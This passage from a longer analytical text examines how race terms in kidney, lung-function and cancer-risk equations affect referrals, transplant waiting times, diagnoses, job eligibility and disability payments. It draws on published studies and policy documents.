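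The EKFC equation has no race term. It divides a patient's creatinine by Q, the median creatinine of healthy people of the same sex in the relevant population. For a patient over 40 whose creatinine is above Q, the formula is

eGFR = 107.3 × (Scr/Q)^−1.132 × 0.990^(age − 40)

For White European men aged 25 and over, Q is 0.90 mg/dl, which gives the 55-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.4 a result of 56.0, almost the same as his non-Black result from the 2009 equation. Gansevoort and colleagues describe Q as a value for different populations rather than different races, but they list separate values for Black Europeans, 0.12 higher for men and 0.04 higher for women. With a Q of 1.02, the same man gets 64.5, while the 2009 equation with its race factor gives 64.7. For men at least, a population-specific Q based on European data can reproduce the American race term almost exactly. A laboratory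 that is not allowed to record ethnicity would have to use a single Q for all men, and with a Q of 0.90, a Black man of the same age and creatinine would also get 56.0.

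## Referrals and transplant waiting times after the equation changed

The 2021 equation changed kidney function estimates across the US, but its effect on patients depended on how those estimates were used. Doctors weigh eGFR along with many other factors when deciding whether to refer someone to a kidney specialist, and referrals hardly changed after the new equation was adopted, at least in one large Californian health system. The transplant waiting list, by contrast, has a rule that depends on whether eGFR is above 20. Thousands of people had lost months or years of priority on the list because of the old race term, and the transplant network decided to restore that time.

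### Referrals at Stanford

Stanford Health Care switched from the 2009 equation to the 2021 equation on 1 December 2021. Its computers calculate eGFR automatically from routine blood tests, so doctors received the new values without doing anything. Cusick, Chertow and colleagues (2024) studied what happened after the switch in *Algorithmic Changes Are Not Enough*, using the records of 547,194 adults who had a creatinine or cystatin C test there between January 2019 and September 2023.

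The researchers calculated 1.4 million estimates from after the switch with both equations. For Black patients, the new equation gave estimates that were 10% lower on average and put 18% of them in a more severe stage of kidney disease. For everyone else, estimates were 5% higher on average, and 12% moved to a less severe stage.

To see whether decisions changed too, Cusick and colleagues used an interrupted time series. This method projects the earlier trend forward and compares it with what happened after the change. Their model for the quarterly rate of referrals was

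log(rate) = β₀ + β₁T + β₂A + β₃X

where T is the number of quarters since the start of the study. A stands for the new equation and rises in steps from 0 before the switch to 1 after it, because Stanford's hospitals and clinics took about nine months to adopt the equation almost fully. X is the median wait between a referral and the appointment. The researchers included it because the wait grew from 32 days in 2019 to 100 in 2023, and overfull clinics could have hidden an effect. The quantity of interest is e^β₂, the ratio of the rate with the new equation to the rate without it.

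Stanford's switch to the new equation did not clearly change referrals of Black patients, although lower estimates should have led to more. The rate after the switch was 34 per 10,000 patients per quarter (95% confidence interval 29 to 39), against an estimated 38 (28 to 53) had Stanford kept the old equation, a difference well within the uncertainty. Visits to kidney specialists were almost identical, at 188 and 189 per 10,000. Among other patients, referrals were 20 per 10,000 with the new equation and an estimated 21 without it.

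This is weaker evidence of no effect than it may appear. Only 24,373 of the patients, or 5%, were Black, and 687 of them had a referral during the study, about 38 per quarter. Chance alone could easily move that quarterly count by a dozen either way. The adjusted ratio for referrals was 0.84, with a confidence interval from 0.57 to 1.23, so the data are compatible with anything from a 43% fall to a 23% rise. The result for visits is more precise and makes a change of more than about 17% unlikely. The pandemic also disrupted care during the study, and Cusick and colleagues warn that a health system with more Black patients might see different results.

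Still, there are good reasons to expect a small effect. Doctors also base referrals on albumin in the urine and on conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. Most of the patients who changed stage also had fairly healthy kidneys, since 58% of the changes were between the two mildest stages, which meet at an eGFR of 90. A doctor has little reason to refer someone whose estimate has gone from 95 to 86. With either equation, about 9% of Black patients' measurements were below 30, the range for severe kidney disease.

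Cusick and colleagues also point out that Black patients were already seeing kidney specialists more often than others, both at Stanford and in earlier studies. They conclude that disparities in kidney disease come largely from causes other than referral, such as poverty, lack of insurance and poor housing. That may be right, but a higher referral rate does not prove referrals were adequate. Black patients at Stanford were referred at about 1.7 times the rate of other patients, while Black Americans with kidney disease are at least three times as likely as White Americans to progress to kidney failure.

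### A waiting list with a threshold of 20

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for the US waiting list, gives considerable weight to waiting time when it offers kidneys from deceased donors. According to *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate* (Poff, 2022), an adult who registers with a GFR of 20 or less starts accruing waiting time on the day of registration. An adult who registers with a higher GFR starts accruing it when their GFR falls to 20. For adults on regular dialysis, waiting time is counted from the day dialysis began, even if that was before registration.

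The race term could therefore delay the start of a Black patient's transplant waiting time. If the patient's eGFR was 20 without the race term, the 2009 equation's factor of 1.159 raised it to 23.2, and waiting time could not start until the kidneys declined further or dialysis began. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, compared the two calculations in 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease and found that eGFR fell below 20 sooner without the race term.

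The network's board voted on 27 June 2022 to ban estimates that include race, and the ban took effect on 27 July. It was not retroactive, so candidates already on the list kept whatever waiting time the old estimates had given them. The board approved a second policy on 5 December 2022 to correct this, though some press accounts wrongly date its approval to December 2023. According to OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*, the policy took effect on 5 January 2023 and required transplant centres to review their lists, request corrections for all eligible candidates and sign a statement that they had done so by 3 January 2024. The committees that drafted it had planned to make the review voluntary, but most respondents to the public consultation wanted it to be compulsory.

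To qualify, a candidate must be recorded as Black and have an old test result that was above 20 with race in the calculation and would have been 20 or less without it. In Poff's examples, a candidate whose eGFR falls from 22 to 19 qualifies, while one whose eGFR falls from 14 to 11 does not, because 14 was already low enough. For candidates who qualify, the network moves the start of their waiting time back to the date of the test.

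The policy, like the ban, allows any formula without race. The committees considered requiring the 2021 equation but decided against it. The choice of formula can determine who qualifies. For a Black man of 55 with a creatinine of 3.3 mg/dl, the 2009 equation gives 23.0 with the race term and 19.8 without it, while the refitted 2021 equation gives 21.2. He qualifies if the centre drops the race term but not if it uses the 2021 equation. The 2021 equation was the more accurate of the two for Black patients in tests against measured GFR. Dropping the race term was easier to document, because large laboratories had for years printed a "Black" and a "non-Black" value on the same report, and the network accepts such a report as proof.

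Corrections can also go back further than the ordinary rules allow. A White candidate whose eGFR fell to 19 two years before registration gets no credit for those years unless dialysis had begun, while a Black candidate with a qualifying test from the same date gets credit for both. The extra credit is meant to address the possibility that an inflated estimate may have delayed referral and therefore registration. Some committee members replied that late referral harms candidates of every race, and they wanted to exclude people who had entered the list through dialysis. The committees kept those candidates in but required that the old estimate cross 20.

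The correction therefore assumes that without the race term, a candidate would have joined the list as soon as eGFR reached 20. This is probably generous for many people, because if the Stanford result holds elsewhere, lower estimates do not bring patients to a specialist much sooner. But nobody can reconstruct when each person would have registered, and using the test date at least gives every centre the same rule. The committees rejected the simpler option of crediting everyone with the same amount of time because the delay varied so much from person to person.

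### Transplants after the 2023 policy

In the *1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report*, Howell (2024) counted waiting-time corrections for 13,528 patients in the first year. The median gain was 1.7 years, a quarter of the corrected registrations gained more than 2.9 years, and the largest gain was 21 years. Centres made only 145 corrections in January and February 2023 but 2,320 in June, so any effect on transplants should have built up over the year.

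A national evaluation by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026, covered 181,314 transplant candidates, 31.1% of them Black. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates had their waiting times corrected between January 2023 and June 2025. The median gain was again 1.7 years, and the total was 51,061 years. In an interrupted time series, the start of the policy coincided with an increase of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. The change among all other candidates was 0.6, which was not statistically significant.

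After this jump, the rate for Black candidates levelled off. HealthDay reports a subsequent decline of 0.10 transplants per 1,000 listings per month, the same as for other candidates, so there is no sign that the gain specific to Black candidates wore off.

Other results support the view that waiting time was the cause. ConsultantLive's *Rewriting Race-Based eGFR Equation Changed Kidney Transplant Access* reports that transplants from deceased donors increased among Black candidates, whether or not they had started dialysis, while transplants from living donors did not change significantly. This is expected because living donors usually give a kidney to someone they have chosen, whatever that person's place on the waiting list. *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024) had already found a similar pattern among 166,099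 adult candidates over the 14 months before and after the policy began. After adjustment for age, diagnosis, insurance and other characteristics, the rate of transplants from deceased donors rose significantly for Black candidates but not for others. Deaths on the waiting list fell in both groups, with no apparent difference between them.

L. Ebony Boulware, a medical school dean who wrote a commentary on the Khazanchi study, said the findings suggest that better care for Black patients "did not harm individuals of other races", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test*. This needs some qualification, because moving one person up a queue for a fixed number of kidneys moves someone else down. If the supply had stayed the same, a gain of 5.3 per 1,000 for the 31% of candidates who are Black would have meant a loss of about 2.4 per 1,000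 for the others, which would be hard to detect.

*2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) shows that the number of kidney transplants rose from 49,296 in the two years before the July 2022 ban to 54,621 in the two years after it. White patients received more transplants than before (21,843, up from 20,998), although their share fell from 42.6% to 40.0%. So other groups may well have received fewer transplants than they otherwise would have, without any fall in their actual numbers. Whether that counts as harm depends on whether they should have had the priority they lost. If the race term had wrongly held Black candidates back, others had been receiving some kidneys earlier than they should have.

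The effect of the ban is harder to isolate, because the 2023 policy followed within six months. Li found that the share of new Black registrations made before the start of dialysis rose from 25.4% to 28.6%, as one would expect if people could qualify earlier. Black candidates' chance of receiving a deceased donor's kidney within a year of registering also rose, from 23.7% to 26.9%. But the chance for Asian candidates, who had never been subject to the race term, rose about as much, from 18.0% to 21.3%, so at least some of the improvement probably had causes other than the ban.

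### Candidates who did not get time back

Khazanchi told reporters it was surprising that fewer than one in three Black candidates had received a correction. Jesse Schold, a transplant researcher at the University of Colorado, similarly found that 32% of Black candidates' listings were corrected in the policy's first year. *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026) reports that the share also varied between transplant centres.

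Many of these people may have lost nothing to the race term. Some learned they had kidney disease only after their kidneys had failed, so no earlier estimate had delayed them. Others had been tested, but the race term never moved their estimates from one side of 20 to the other. An unknown number did lose time but could not prove it, because their old results were held by another hospital, a dialysis clinic or a private laboratory.

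At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, whether candidates got waiting time back depended heavily on their records. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, followed the 274 Black candidates whom the centre had to review. Of these, 109 got time back, 298 years in all. For 104 others, staff found no qualifying test in the hospital's own records. The remaining 61 had already left the list, received a transplant or died before the review reached them. People who got time back were more likely to have a usable estimate from when they joined the list, while for the rest, staff more often had only blood tests taken during dialysis. By then a patient's eGFR is usually far below 20 with either formula, so staff can learn little from such tests about when it fell to 20.

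Schold suggests that patients with better access to health care had more old test results on record. If so, the policy gave the most help to Black patients who already had the best access to care. The Northwestern data do not support this, since the two groups came from equally deprived neighbourhoods on average and had similar education and insurance. But the sample is small, and everyone in it was already on a transplant list.

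Centres probably also differed in how thoroughly they searched for corrections. At Northwestern, 40% of the candidates under review got waiting time back, and Obayemi and colleagues cite two other centres where the figures were 26% and 54%. Differences between patients could explain part of that range. All 230 US kidney transplant centres signed a statement that they had submitted every correction due, but the signatures are poor evidence that each centre searched thoroughly. The committees had considered asking each centre for a full list of its Black candidates, with a decision on each one, but chose the signed statement because a new data collection would have required another public consultation and delayed the policy.

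The network tightened its rules on 10 September 2025. Centres must now have a written procedure that names the records they will search, note the result in each patient's file and tell candidates whether they qualify, according to OPTN's *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025) and the board's briefing on it. The review continues for everyone who joins the list. Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026) reports that a federal judge was considering in February whether a lawsuit over the lost waiting time could proceed as a class action. The plaintiffs allege that Cedars-Sinai hospital and the organisation that manages the waiting list used race-based estimates that delayed thousands of Black patients.

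### Why the repair needed recorded race

Centres needed to know candidates' race to find those whom the race term had harmed, although the network had just banned race from the calculation. The network gave them a file called "Current Waitlisted African American Candidates", which OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* describes as a list of candidates whose recorded races include Black.

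The laboratory reports could not have replaced this list, because identifying the patients who lost waiting time also requires their recorded race. A report that prints both 23.0 and 19.8 looks the same for a Black patient as for a White patient, but doctors would have used 23.0 for the Black patient and 19.8 for the White patient.

Poff (2025), in *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, notes that centres do not assess candidates whom the list records as White. An error in the recorded race can therefore keep an eligible candidate from being assessed. The 2025 rules require centres to confirm each new candidate's race. Some people who commented on the draft worried that a careless procedure would exclude candidates of mixed background. The network left the details to each centre.

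If hospitals had deleted race from their files when they deleted it from the equation, the new estimates would have been the same. But no one could have identified the candidates who were owed waiting time, and Khazanchi and colleagues could not have checked whether Black patients received more transplants. Estimating race from surnames and addresses, as lenders do, might be good enough to measure an average gap, but it would be a poor basis for deciding one person's place on the waiting list. Correcting waiting times also depended on old creatinine results and a formula simple enough to recalculate years later.

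### Uneven adoption and drug doses

The ban covers only the transplant network's own rules. For other decisions, health systems have changed equations at their own pace. Northwestern stopped using race on 2 November 2021, eight months before the ban took effect. At Stanford, about 5% of visits with an eGFR after the official switch still used the 2009 equation, and another 4% used the even older MDRD equation. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (November 2026) described a growing number of specialties and institutions moving away from race-based tools. But a month earlier, McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026), which introduced a panel of clinicians for a pharmacy magazine, called health systems' adoption of the 2021 equation uneven.

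The change of equation matters to pharmacists because the kidneys clear many drugs, and prescribers reduce the dose or avoid the drug when kidney function is low. Suppose the full dose of a drug requires an eGFR of at least 60. In the previous section, the 2021 equation moved a 55-year-old Black man's estimate from above 60 to below it. He would get the full dose at a hospital that still uses the 2009 equation with race and a reduced dose at one that has switched. The non-Black man whose estimate rose above 60 would get a reduced dose at the first hospital and the full dose at the second.

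Too much of a drug can be toxic, and too little may fail to treat the disease. It is less clear how often the change of equation has altered real prescriptions. Cusick and colleagues list eligibility for medication among the decisions it might affect, but they did not study it at Stanford, partly because the numbers were too small.

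## Lung function equations averaged across race

Doctors measure directly how much air a patient's lungs can move. In spirometry, the standard test, the patient takes a deep breath and blows it out as hard as possible into a machine, which records the volume expelled in the first second (FEV₁) and the total volume expelled (the forced vital capacity, or FVC). Doctors need a reference to interpret these volumes, because taller people have larger lungs and adults lose capacity as they age. A reference equation therefore predicts the volumes expected from a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. For many years the recommended equations also used race.

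Doctors act on the distance between the measurement and the prediction. They express it as a percentage of the predicted value or as a z-score:

z = ((M/P)^L − 1) / (L × S)

Here M is the measured volume, P is the predicted volume, S is the spread among healthy people as a fraction of P, and L is a correction for skewness. When L is 1, z is the number of standard deviations between the measured and predicted volumes. By convention, a result is abnormal if it falls below the 5th percentile of healthy people, a z-score of about −1.645, so one healthy person in twenty has an abnormal result.

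The race term in the kidney equation raised a Black patient's estimated function. Race also raised a Black patient's score in the lung equations, by lowering the volume expected of that patient. In *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis*, Ekström and Mannino (2022) applied different versions of one equation to the same Black adults. The average predicted FEV₁ was 3.5 litres with the version for White people, 3.2 with the one for people of other or mixed ancestry, and 3.0 with the one for Black people.

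Suppose a Black patient with these three predictions blows 2.4 litres. That is 69%, 75% or 80% of the predicted value, depending on the prediction used. If L is 1 and S is 0.14, the z-scores are −2.24, −1.79 and −1.43, and only the last counts as normal.

### A race-free reference and a race-linked score

In the linear model from the first section, let Y be the volume of air a healthy person exhales. A race-specific reference includes the race term cA, so the difference between measured and predicted volume averages zero in both groups. A shared reference omits the term, so the average difference varies between the groups by c, minus whatever leaks into the prediction through age, sex and height.

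A gap of this kind is an error in a kidney function estimate, but in lung testing the distance from the prediction is the result that doctors use. Adibi and Sadatsafavi point out that z-scores from race-specific equations therefore do not correlate with race and so satisfy independence, while z-scores from a race-free equation do correlate with it.

When Ekström and Mannino compared each group with its own reference, 8.5% of White adults and 9.3% of Black adults had an abnormally low FEV₁. When they used the "other or mixed" reference for everyone, the figures were 5.1% and 21.3%.

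The reason healthy Black adults have lower average lung volumes determines which pair of numbers is closer to the truth. If the difference is harmless, like a difference in height, the shared reference labels healthy people as ill, but if it comes from polluted air, dangerous work or poverty, the race-specific reference treats damage as normal. Rossiter and Weill's 1974 study of asbestos workers helped establish race adjustment in the US. They attributed the difference to body build and thought it was too consistent for social or economic causes to matter much.

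The usual biological explanation for racial differences in lung function is that Black people have shorter trunks, and therefore smaller chests, for their standing height. Bowerman, Bhakta and colleagues (2023), in *A Race-neutral Approach to the Interpretation of Lung Function Measurements*, tested this on 6,984 people from a US health survey. Adding sitting height made the predictions slightly more precise but did not explain the differences between racial groups. As with muscle mass and creatinine, the standard biological explanation accounted for less than its supporters had assumed, although this does not show that the remaining difference is social.

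### From four equations to one weighted average

The Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), an international group of researchers, based its GLI-2012 equations on measurements of about 74,000 healthy people. The equations predicted lung function separately for White, African American, Northeast Asian and Southeast Asian people. A fifth version, "Other", averaged those four and applied to everyone else.

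Bowerman and colleagues built the replacement, GLI-Global, from the same measurements without race as an input. An ordinary refit would have produced an equation close to a White reference, because 77.4% of the people in the data were of European ancestry and only 4.8% were African American. The researchers therefore used inverse-probability weights, which weighted each person in inverse proportion to their group's share of the data, so that each of the four groups contributed a quarter of the total. An African American participant counted about 16 times as much as a European one. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended GLI-Global for all patients, and its European counterpart endorsed the change.

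The weights balanced the groups overall but not at each age. Graham, Marcoux and colleagues (2025) found in *Anomalous Differences Between the Global Lung Function Initiative 2023 and 2012 Spirometry* that the European share of the weighted data rises steadily from age 25 to 95. Europeans had the largest volumes, so the equation underestimates how fast lungs shrink with age. For women over 78 and men over 91 of average height, GLI-Global predicts a larger FVC than any of the four group equations it replaced, so these patients' lungs look worse than they would under any of the old equations. In children the error is in the opposite direction, and by age 19 the predicted FVC is about 8% below the old European value.

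This is proxy leakage through age, much like that in the refitted kidney equation, and its direction again depends on who was in the data. Sparse data made the leakage worse. Among men aged 90 to 95, a single Northeast Asian participant, weighted 18.4 times as heavily as a European, produced a visible spike in that group's contribution. Graham and colleagues recommend using the old "Other" equation for everyone instead. It also ignores the patient's race, but it avoids the problem by averaging four finished predictions at each age.

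### How the 62% figure arises

Adibi and Sadatsafavi argue that any averaged reference contains an assumption about the cause of the racial gap, even if its developers didn't intend one. They write a person's lung function as an ideal value minus a loss caused by harmful social and environmental exposures. Let φ be the share of the Black–White gap that comes from a difference in average losses, so that φ = 1 means exposures explain the whole gap.

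A reference could aim to predict what a Black patient would blow if Black people had the same average exposures as White people. It would have to start from the Black prediction and add back exactly the share φ of the gap. The share that GLI-Global actually adds back is

φ = (P_Global − P_Black) / (P_White − P_Black)

where P_Black and P_White are the GLI-2012 predictions for someone of the same age, sex and height. If these are 3.0 and 3.5 litres and GLI-Global predicts 3.31, φ is 0.31/0.5, or 62%.

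The ratio varies from person to person, so Adibi and Sadatsafavi looked for the single value that fits best. They took 2,089 Black adults from the US health survey of 2007–2012, moved each person's predicted FEV₁ gradually from the Black value towards the White one, and recalculated the z-scores at each step. The z-scores were closest to those from GLI-Global, by mean squared difference, when the prediction had moved 62% of the way. Matching percentages of the predicted value gave 63%. For Asian adults the figure was 39%.

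An earlier study led by Adibi, cited for comparison, attributed 26.3% of the Black–White gap in FEV₁ and 6.6% of the Asian–White gap to social determinants of health. By that estimate, GLI-Global predicts lung function that is too high for healthy Black and Asian people and will lead to overdiagnosis of lung disease in both groups.

As Adibi and Sadatsafavi say, the 62% is a property of the equation, not evidence of why lungs differ. It comes largely from the choice of groups and weights. If the data had contained only Black and White participants, equal weighting would have put the prediction about halfway between the two groups and φ near 50%, whatever the cause of the gap.

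The 26.3% is also an uncertain estimate. It comes from the same survey years and counts only the exposures that the survey recorded. Pollution or poor nutrition in early childhood could easily be missing, which would make the true share larger. The estimate also does not show that the old equations were right. Every reference assumes some value of φ. GLI-2012 gives every Black patient the Black prediction, which amounts to assuming that φ is 0, while using the White prediction for everyone would assume 100%. If the true value is 26%, GLI-2012 is wrong by 26 percentage points and GLI-Global by 36.

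### A wrong equation that predicts death better

Several researchers have tried to settle the matter by testing which equation's scores better predict illness and death. Adibi and Sadatsafavi describe an earlier comparison on 11 clinical outcomes, in which GLI-2012 and GLI-Global were about equally accurate. They then tested this method by adding a deliberately unrealistic third equation that predicts the same FEV₁ for everyone, regardless of age, sex or height.

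They applied all three to people in US health surveys who had smoked, had respiratory symptoms, or had a diagnosed respiratory condition. The table gives the AUC for each outcome. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Outcome | GLI-2012 | GLI-Global | Same prediction for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 10 years | 0.604 | 0.640 | 0.787 |
| Death within 30 years | 0.568 | 0.592 | 0.747 |
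| Hospital admission in the past year | 0.560 | 0.568 | 0.597 |
| Breathlessness on exertion | 0.643 | 0.649 | 0.653 |
| Wheezing in the past year | 0.599 | 0.605 | 0.597 |

The absurd equation, which predicts the same FEV₁ for everybody, was by far the best at predicting death and about as good as the others for symptoms. It probably predicted death well because its score partly reflects age. The score is just the patient's FEV₁ on another scale, and old people have a low FEV₁. A healthy 85-year-old therefore scores worse than a 40-year-old with lung disease and is also more likely to die within ten years. A proper reference equation deliberately removes the effect of age so that the doctor can assess the patient's lungs.

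The same reasoning weakens the smaller comparison between the two real equations. GLI-Global scores still carry information about race, and Black Americans die earlier on average for many reasons unrelated to their lungs. GLI-Global predicts death within ten years better than GLI-2012 does, which could mean that it describes lung health better, or only that race helps to predict death.

Comparing the equations within one racial group does not help either. Each equation predicts the same value for two Black patients of the same age, sex and height, so both equations rank the two in the same order, by their measured lung function. The equations differ mainly in how they rank people of different races against each other, and any other difference between the groups can confound that comparison.

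Lung reference equations are harder to test than the kidney equation, whose estimates researchers could compare with measured GFR in both sick and healthy people. A lung equation predicts the volume patients would exhale if they had never become ill, which researchers cannot measure in people who are already ill. They can check the equation on healthy volunteers, but an equation averaged across race will be off for most racial groups by design. A good fit also does not show that the volunteers' lungs are undamaged, because people who have never smoked and have no diagnosis may still have breathed polluted air all their lives.

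### Evidence for the averaged equations

The best argument for GLI-Global is that people with the same lung volume seem to have similar health risks regardless of race. Adibi and Sadatsafavi cite a 2012 study by Burney and Hooper, which found that Black and White people with the same FVC had the same risk of death. If lower volumes were simply normal for Black people, one would expect a Black person to be healthier than a White person with the same FVC. Later studies reached similar results, and the thoracic societies relied on them when they changed their recommendation. Scores from a shared reference come close to meeting the fairness criterion of sufficiency, while race-specific scores violate it.

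Deaths from other causes could distort this evidence too. If Black people had healthier lungs than White people at the same FVC but died more often of other things, the two effects could cancel out. Measures more directly related to the lungs are therefore more persuasive. *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea* (Non, Bailey and colleagues, 2023) found that race-specific equations had no advantage in explaining abnormalities on chest scans or breathlessness. In *Comparison of Race-Neutral versus Race-Specific Spirometry Equations for Evaluation of Child Asthma*, Black and Hispanic children had more asthma diagnoses and emergency visits than White children with the same score, and GLI-Global's FEV₁ scores narrowed these differences. Emergency visits also depend on access to ordinary care, but one would expect this result if race-specific scores had missed some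 disease.

This evidence suggests that knowing a patient's race adds little when a doctor is deciding whether to investigate breathlessness, though it doesn't prove that GLI-Global sets the threshold for abnormal correctly. A mistaken low score usually leads to further tests, while a mistaken normal score can delay treatment. A mistaken low score can do more harm in a patient with lung cancer, because it could rule out a potentially curative operation.

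### Jobs and disability payments

A low score can also keep someone out of a job. In 1978 the US workplace safety agency required a race adjustment in its rules for workers exposed to cotton dust, to protect Black applicants from discrimination. An employer who screens applicants with a shared reference will reject more Black applicants, including some with healthy lungs.

In projections from the 2007–2012 national survey, replacing GLI-2012 with GLI-Global nearly doubles the share of Black adults whose results could disqualify them from firefighting. About 754,000 Black adults would lose eligibility and 1.27 million White adults would gain it, although few people in either group will ever apply. Average predictive accuracy does not reveal these shifts in eligibility, because a modest change in one group's scores moves many people across a fixed threshold but hardly changes the overall ranking.

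In disability claims, the applicant benefits from a low score. In the same projections, annual payments rise by about $1.1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for White veterans. The race adjustment that protected Black job applicants could also be used to deny Black workers compensation. *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity* (Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues, 2025) recounts a 1990s Baltimore case in which the asbestos manufacturer Owens Corning tried to keep Black workers out of a class action because they did not meet race-specific criteria for impairment. A judge rejected the argument in 1999.

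Adibi and Sadatsafavi attribute this conflict to the impossibility theorem. When average lung volumes differ between groups, no score can both mean the same thing for health in every group and have the same distribution in every group. They consider the first property appropriate for clinical care and the second appropriate for equal opportunity in hiring. This is an argument for choosing a reference equation by its use, whereas the thoracic societies recommend a single equation for everybody.

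Khazanchi and colleagues favour the race-neutral equations for assessing disability, but they doubt that spirometry measures fitness for work. Early studies compared exercise capacity estimated from FEV₁ with capacity measured directly and found differences as large as 150%. If the test is that imprecise, a fixed cut-off will exclude many people who could do the job, and a shared reference will wrongly exclude more Black applicants. Assessing how well a person can perform the work would avoid having to choose a reference.

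Khazanchi and colleagues also want people disadvantaged by the old equations to be able to seek a new disability rating. They model this on the waiting time returned to kidney transplant candidates. For workers who stand to lose money, they suggest a transition period in which both kinds of equation remain acceptable. In July 2025, several federal programmes still required race-based equations. The American Medical Association's guide to rating impairment, which most states use, still recommended them, although its editors had agreed a year earlier to switch.

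### What patients and lung specialists prefer

The public is less enthusiastic about the change than the profession is. In the multinational survey that Adibi and Sadatsafavi report, 40.0% preferred the race-specific lung equations and 28.2% the averaged ones. Only 12.8% agreed that race should never play a part in clinical decisions, and 87.9% were comfortable with its use if their doctor explained the reason. They also cite a nationally representative survey of 1,750 US adults, in which 79.8% wanted their doctor to use all available information, including race.

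These answers deserve some caution. *Multinational Public Opinion on Race, Ethnicity, and Algorithmic Reform in Medicine* reports a survey of volunteers recruited online, who may not represent their countries, and "all available information" is easy to favour. The evidence on specialists is even more limited. In *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation*, a survey by Brems, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), 64% of 66 US lung specialists recommended race-averaged equations and 9% recommended race-specific ones, but only 29% of those invited replied, and nearly all respondents worked in academic medicine.

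In the multinational survey, between 22% and 43% of respondents, depending on the algorithm, did not see themselves in the racial categories offered. With GLI-Global, patients do not have to choose a category, but the equation's weights still depend on the old categories. At some of the original study sites, investigators had assigned a single category to every participant, and all the data for the Black group came from the US.

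## Cancer risk models fitted with and without race

A cancer risk model is easier to test than a lung reference equation because it predicts whether a person will be diagnosed with cancer, or die of it, within some number of years, and researchers can later count how many people did. The records miss undiagnosed cancers, but recorded diagnoses and deaths still follow illness more closely than a label such as health-care spending.

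The race term in the old kidney equation made Black patients look healthier, but the race term in cancer models usually raises their predicted risk, which usually leads to more screening. Removing race from these models can therefore reduce screening for Black patients.

### Colorectal cancer that returns after surgery

After a patient has a colorectal tumour removed, doctors decide how closely to monitor them. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model to guide that decision needs race as an input. They used records from 4,230 patients who had surgery at a large Californian health system between 2008 and 2013. Of these, 2,249 were White, 937 Hispanic, 554 Black, and 490 Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander (called Asian below). Within three years, the cancer had returned in 9.5% of White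 patients and in between 12.5% and 13.8% of patients in each of the other groups.

Khor and colleagues fitted four versions of a Cox model, a standard model of the time until an event. The first left out race. The second had a race term that could vary with the stage of the cancer. The third added interaction terms, which let race change the effect of every other input. The fourth was a separate model for each group. Every prediction came from a model fitted to other patients. They set the threshold for high risk at only 5%, because missing a recurrence does far more harm than an unnecessary test.

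The table gives false-negative rates: the percentage of patients with a recurrence whom the model had placed below the threshold.

| Model | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without race | 3.1 | 8.3 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| With a race term | 7.9 | 7.0 | 9.2 | 1.6 | 7.3 |
| With interactions | 8.1 | 8.5 | 10.2 | 7.6 | 8.6 |
| Separate models | 8.4 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

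Without race, the model missed recurrences least often in White patients, the group with the lowest risk. Combining the miss rates with the recurrence rates gives roughly 34 missed recurrences with or without the race term. With the term, about ten more of them were in White patients and about ten fewer were in all other patients combined. The number among Black patients differed by about one.

Calibration gives a clearer reason to include race. Khor and colleagues measured it with a slope, which is 1 when observed risk rises at the same rate as predicted risk. The model without race had a slope of 1.00 overall but 1.51 among Black patients (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.93), so it overestimated risk for low-risk Black patients and underestimated it for high-risk Black patients. Adding race brought the slope among Black patients to 1.09.

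Khor and colleagues conclude that including race made the model fairer by several measures, but it also widened the gap between the lowest and highest false-positive rates from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points. Including race slightly raised net benefit, which weighs recurrences caught against unnecessary tests, for Hispanic and Asian patients and slightly lowered it for White and Black patients.

The models with interaction terms and the separate models had more equal false-negative rates but predicted worse overall. The AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.68 for both Hispanic and Asian patients. For Asian patients, the calibration slope of the interaction model was only 0.58, so its predictions were far too extreme. This is typical of overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in the data. Only about 60 of the Asian patients had a recurrence within three years, too few to estimate a separate effect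 for every input. Khor and colleagues also attribute the worse performance to the small subgroups, and they think flexible models might do better with much more data.

### Family history that predicts less for Black patients

An input can mean different things in different groups because hospitals or surveys record it less reliably for one of them. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied this problem with family history of colorectal cancer in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*. They used data from an earlier study of 77,836 adults in the southern US, 69.1% of them Black, recruited mainly at community health centres. Black participants reported a family history less often than White participants (5.9% against 8.4%) and answered "don't know" more often (7.2% against 4.4%), although they had more colorectal cancer.

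Missing family histories can distort a model. Suppose two groups of 10,000 people have the same true risks. In each group, 2,000 people have a family history and a 3% risk of cancer, and the other 8,000 have a 1% risk, so each group has 140 cancers. The records are complete for group A but omit half the family histories in group B.

| Recorded family history | Group A | Group B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
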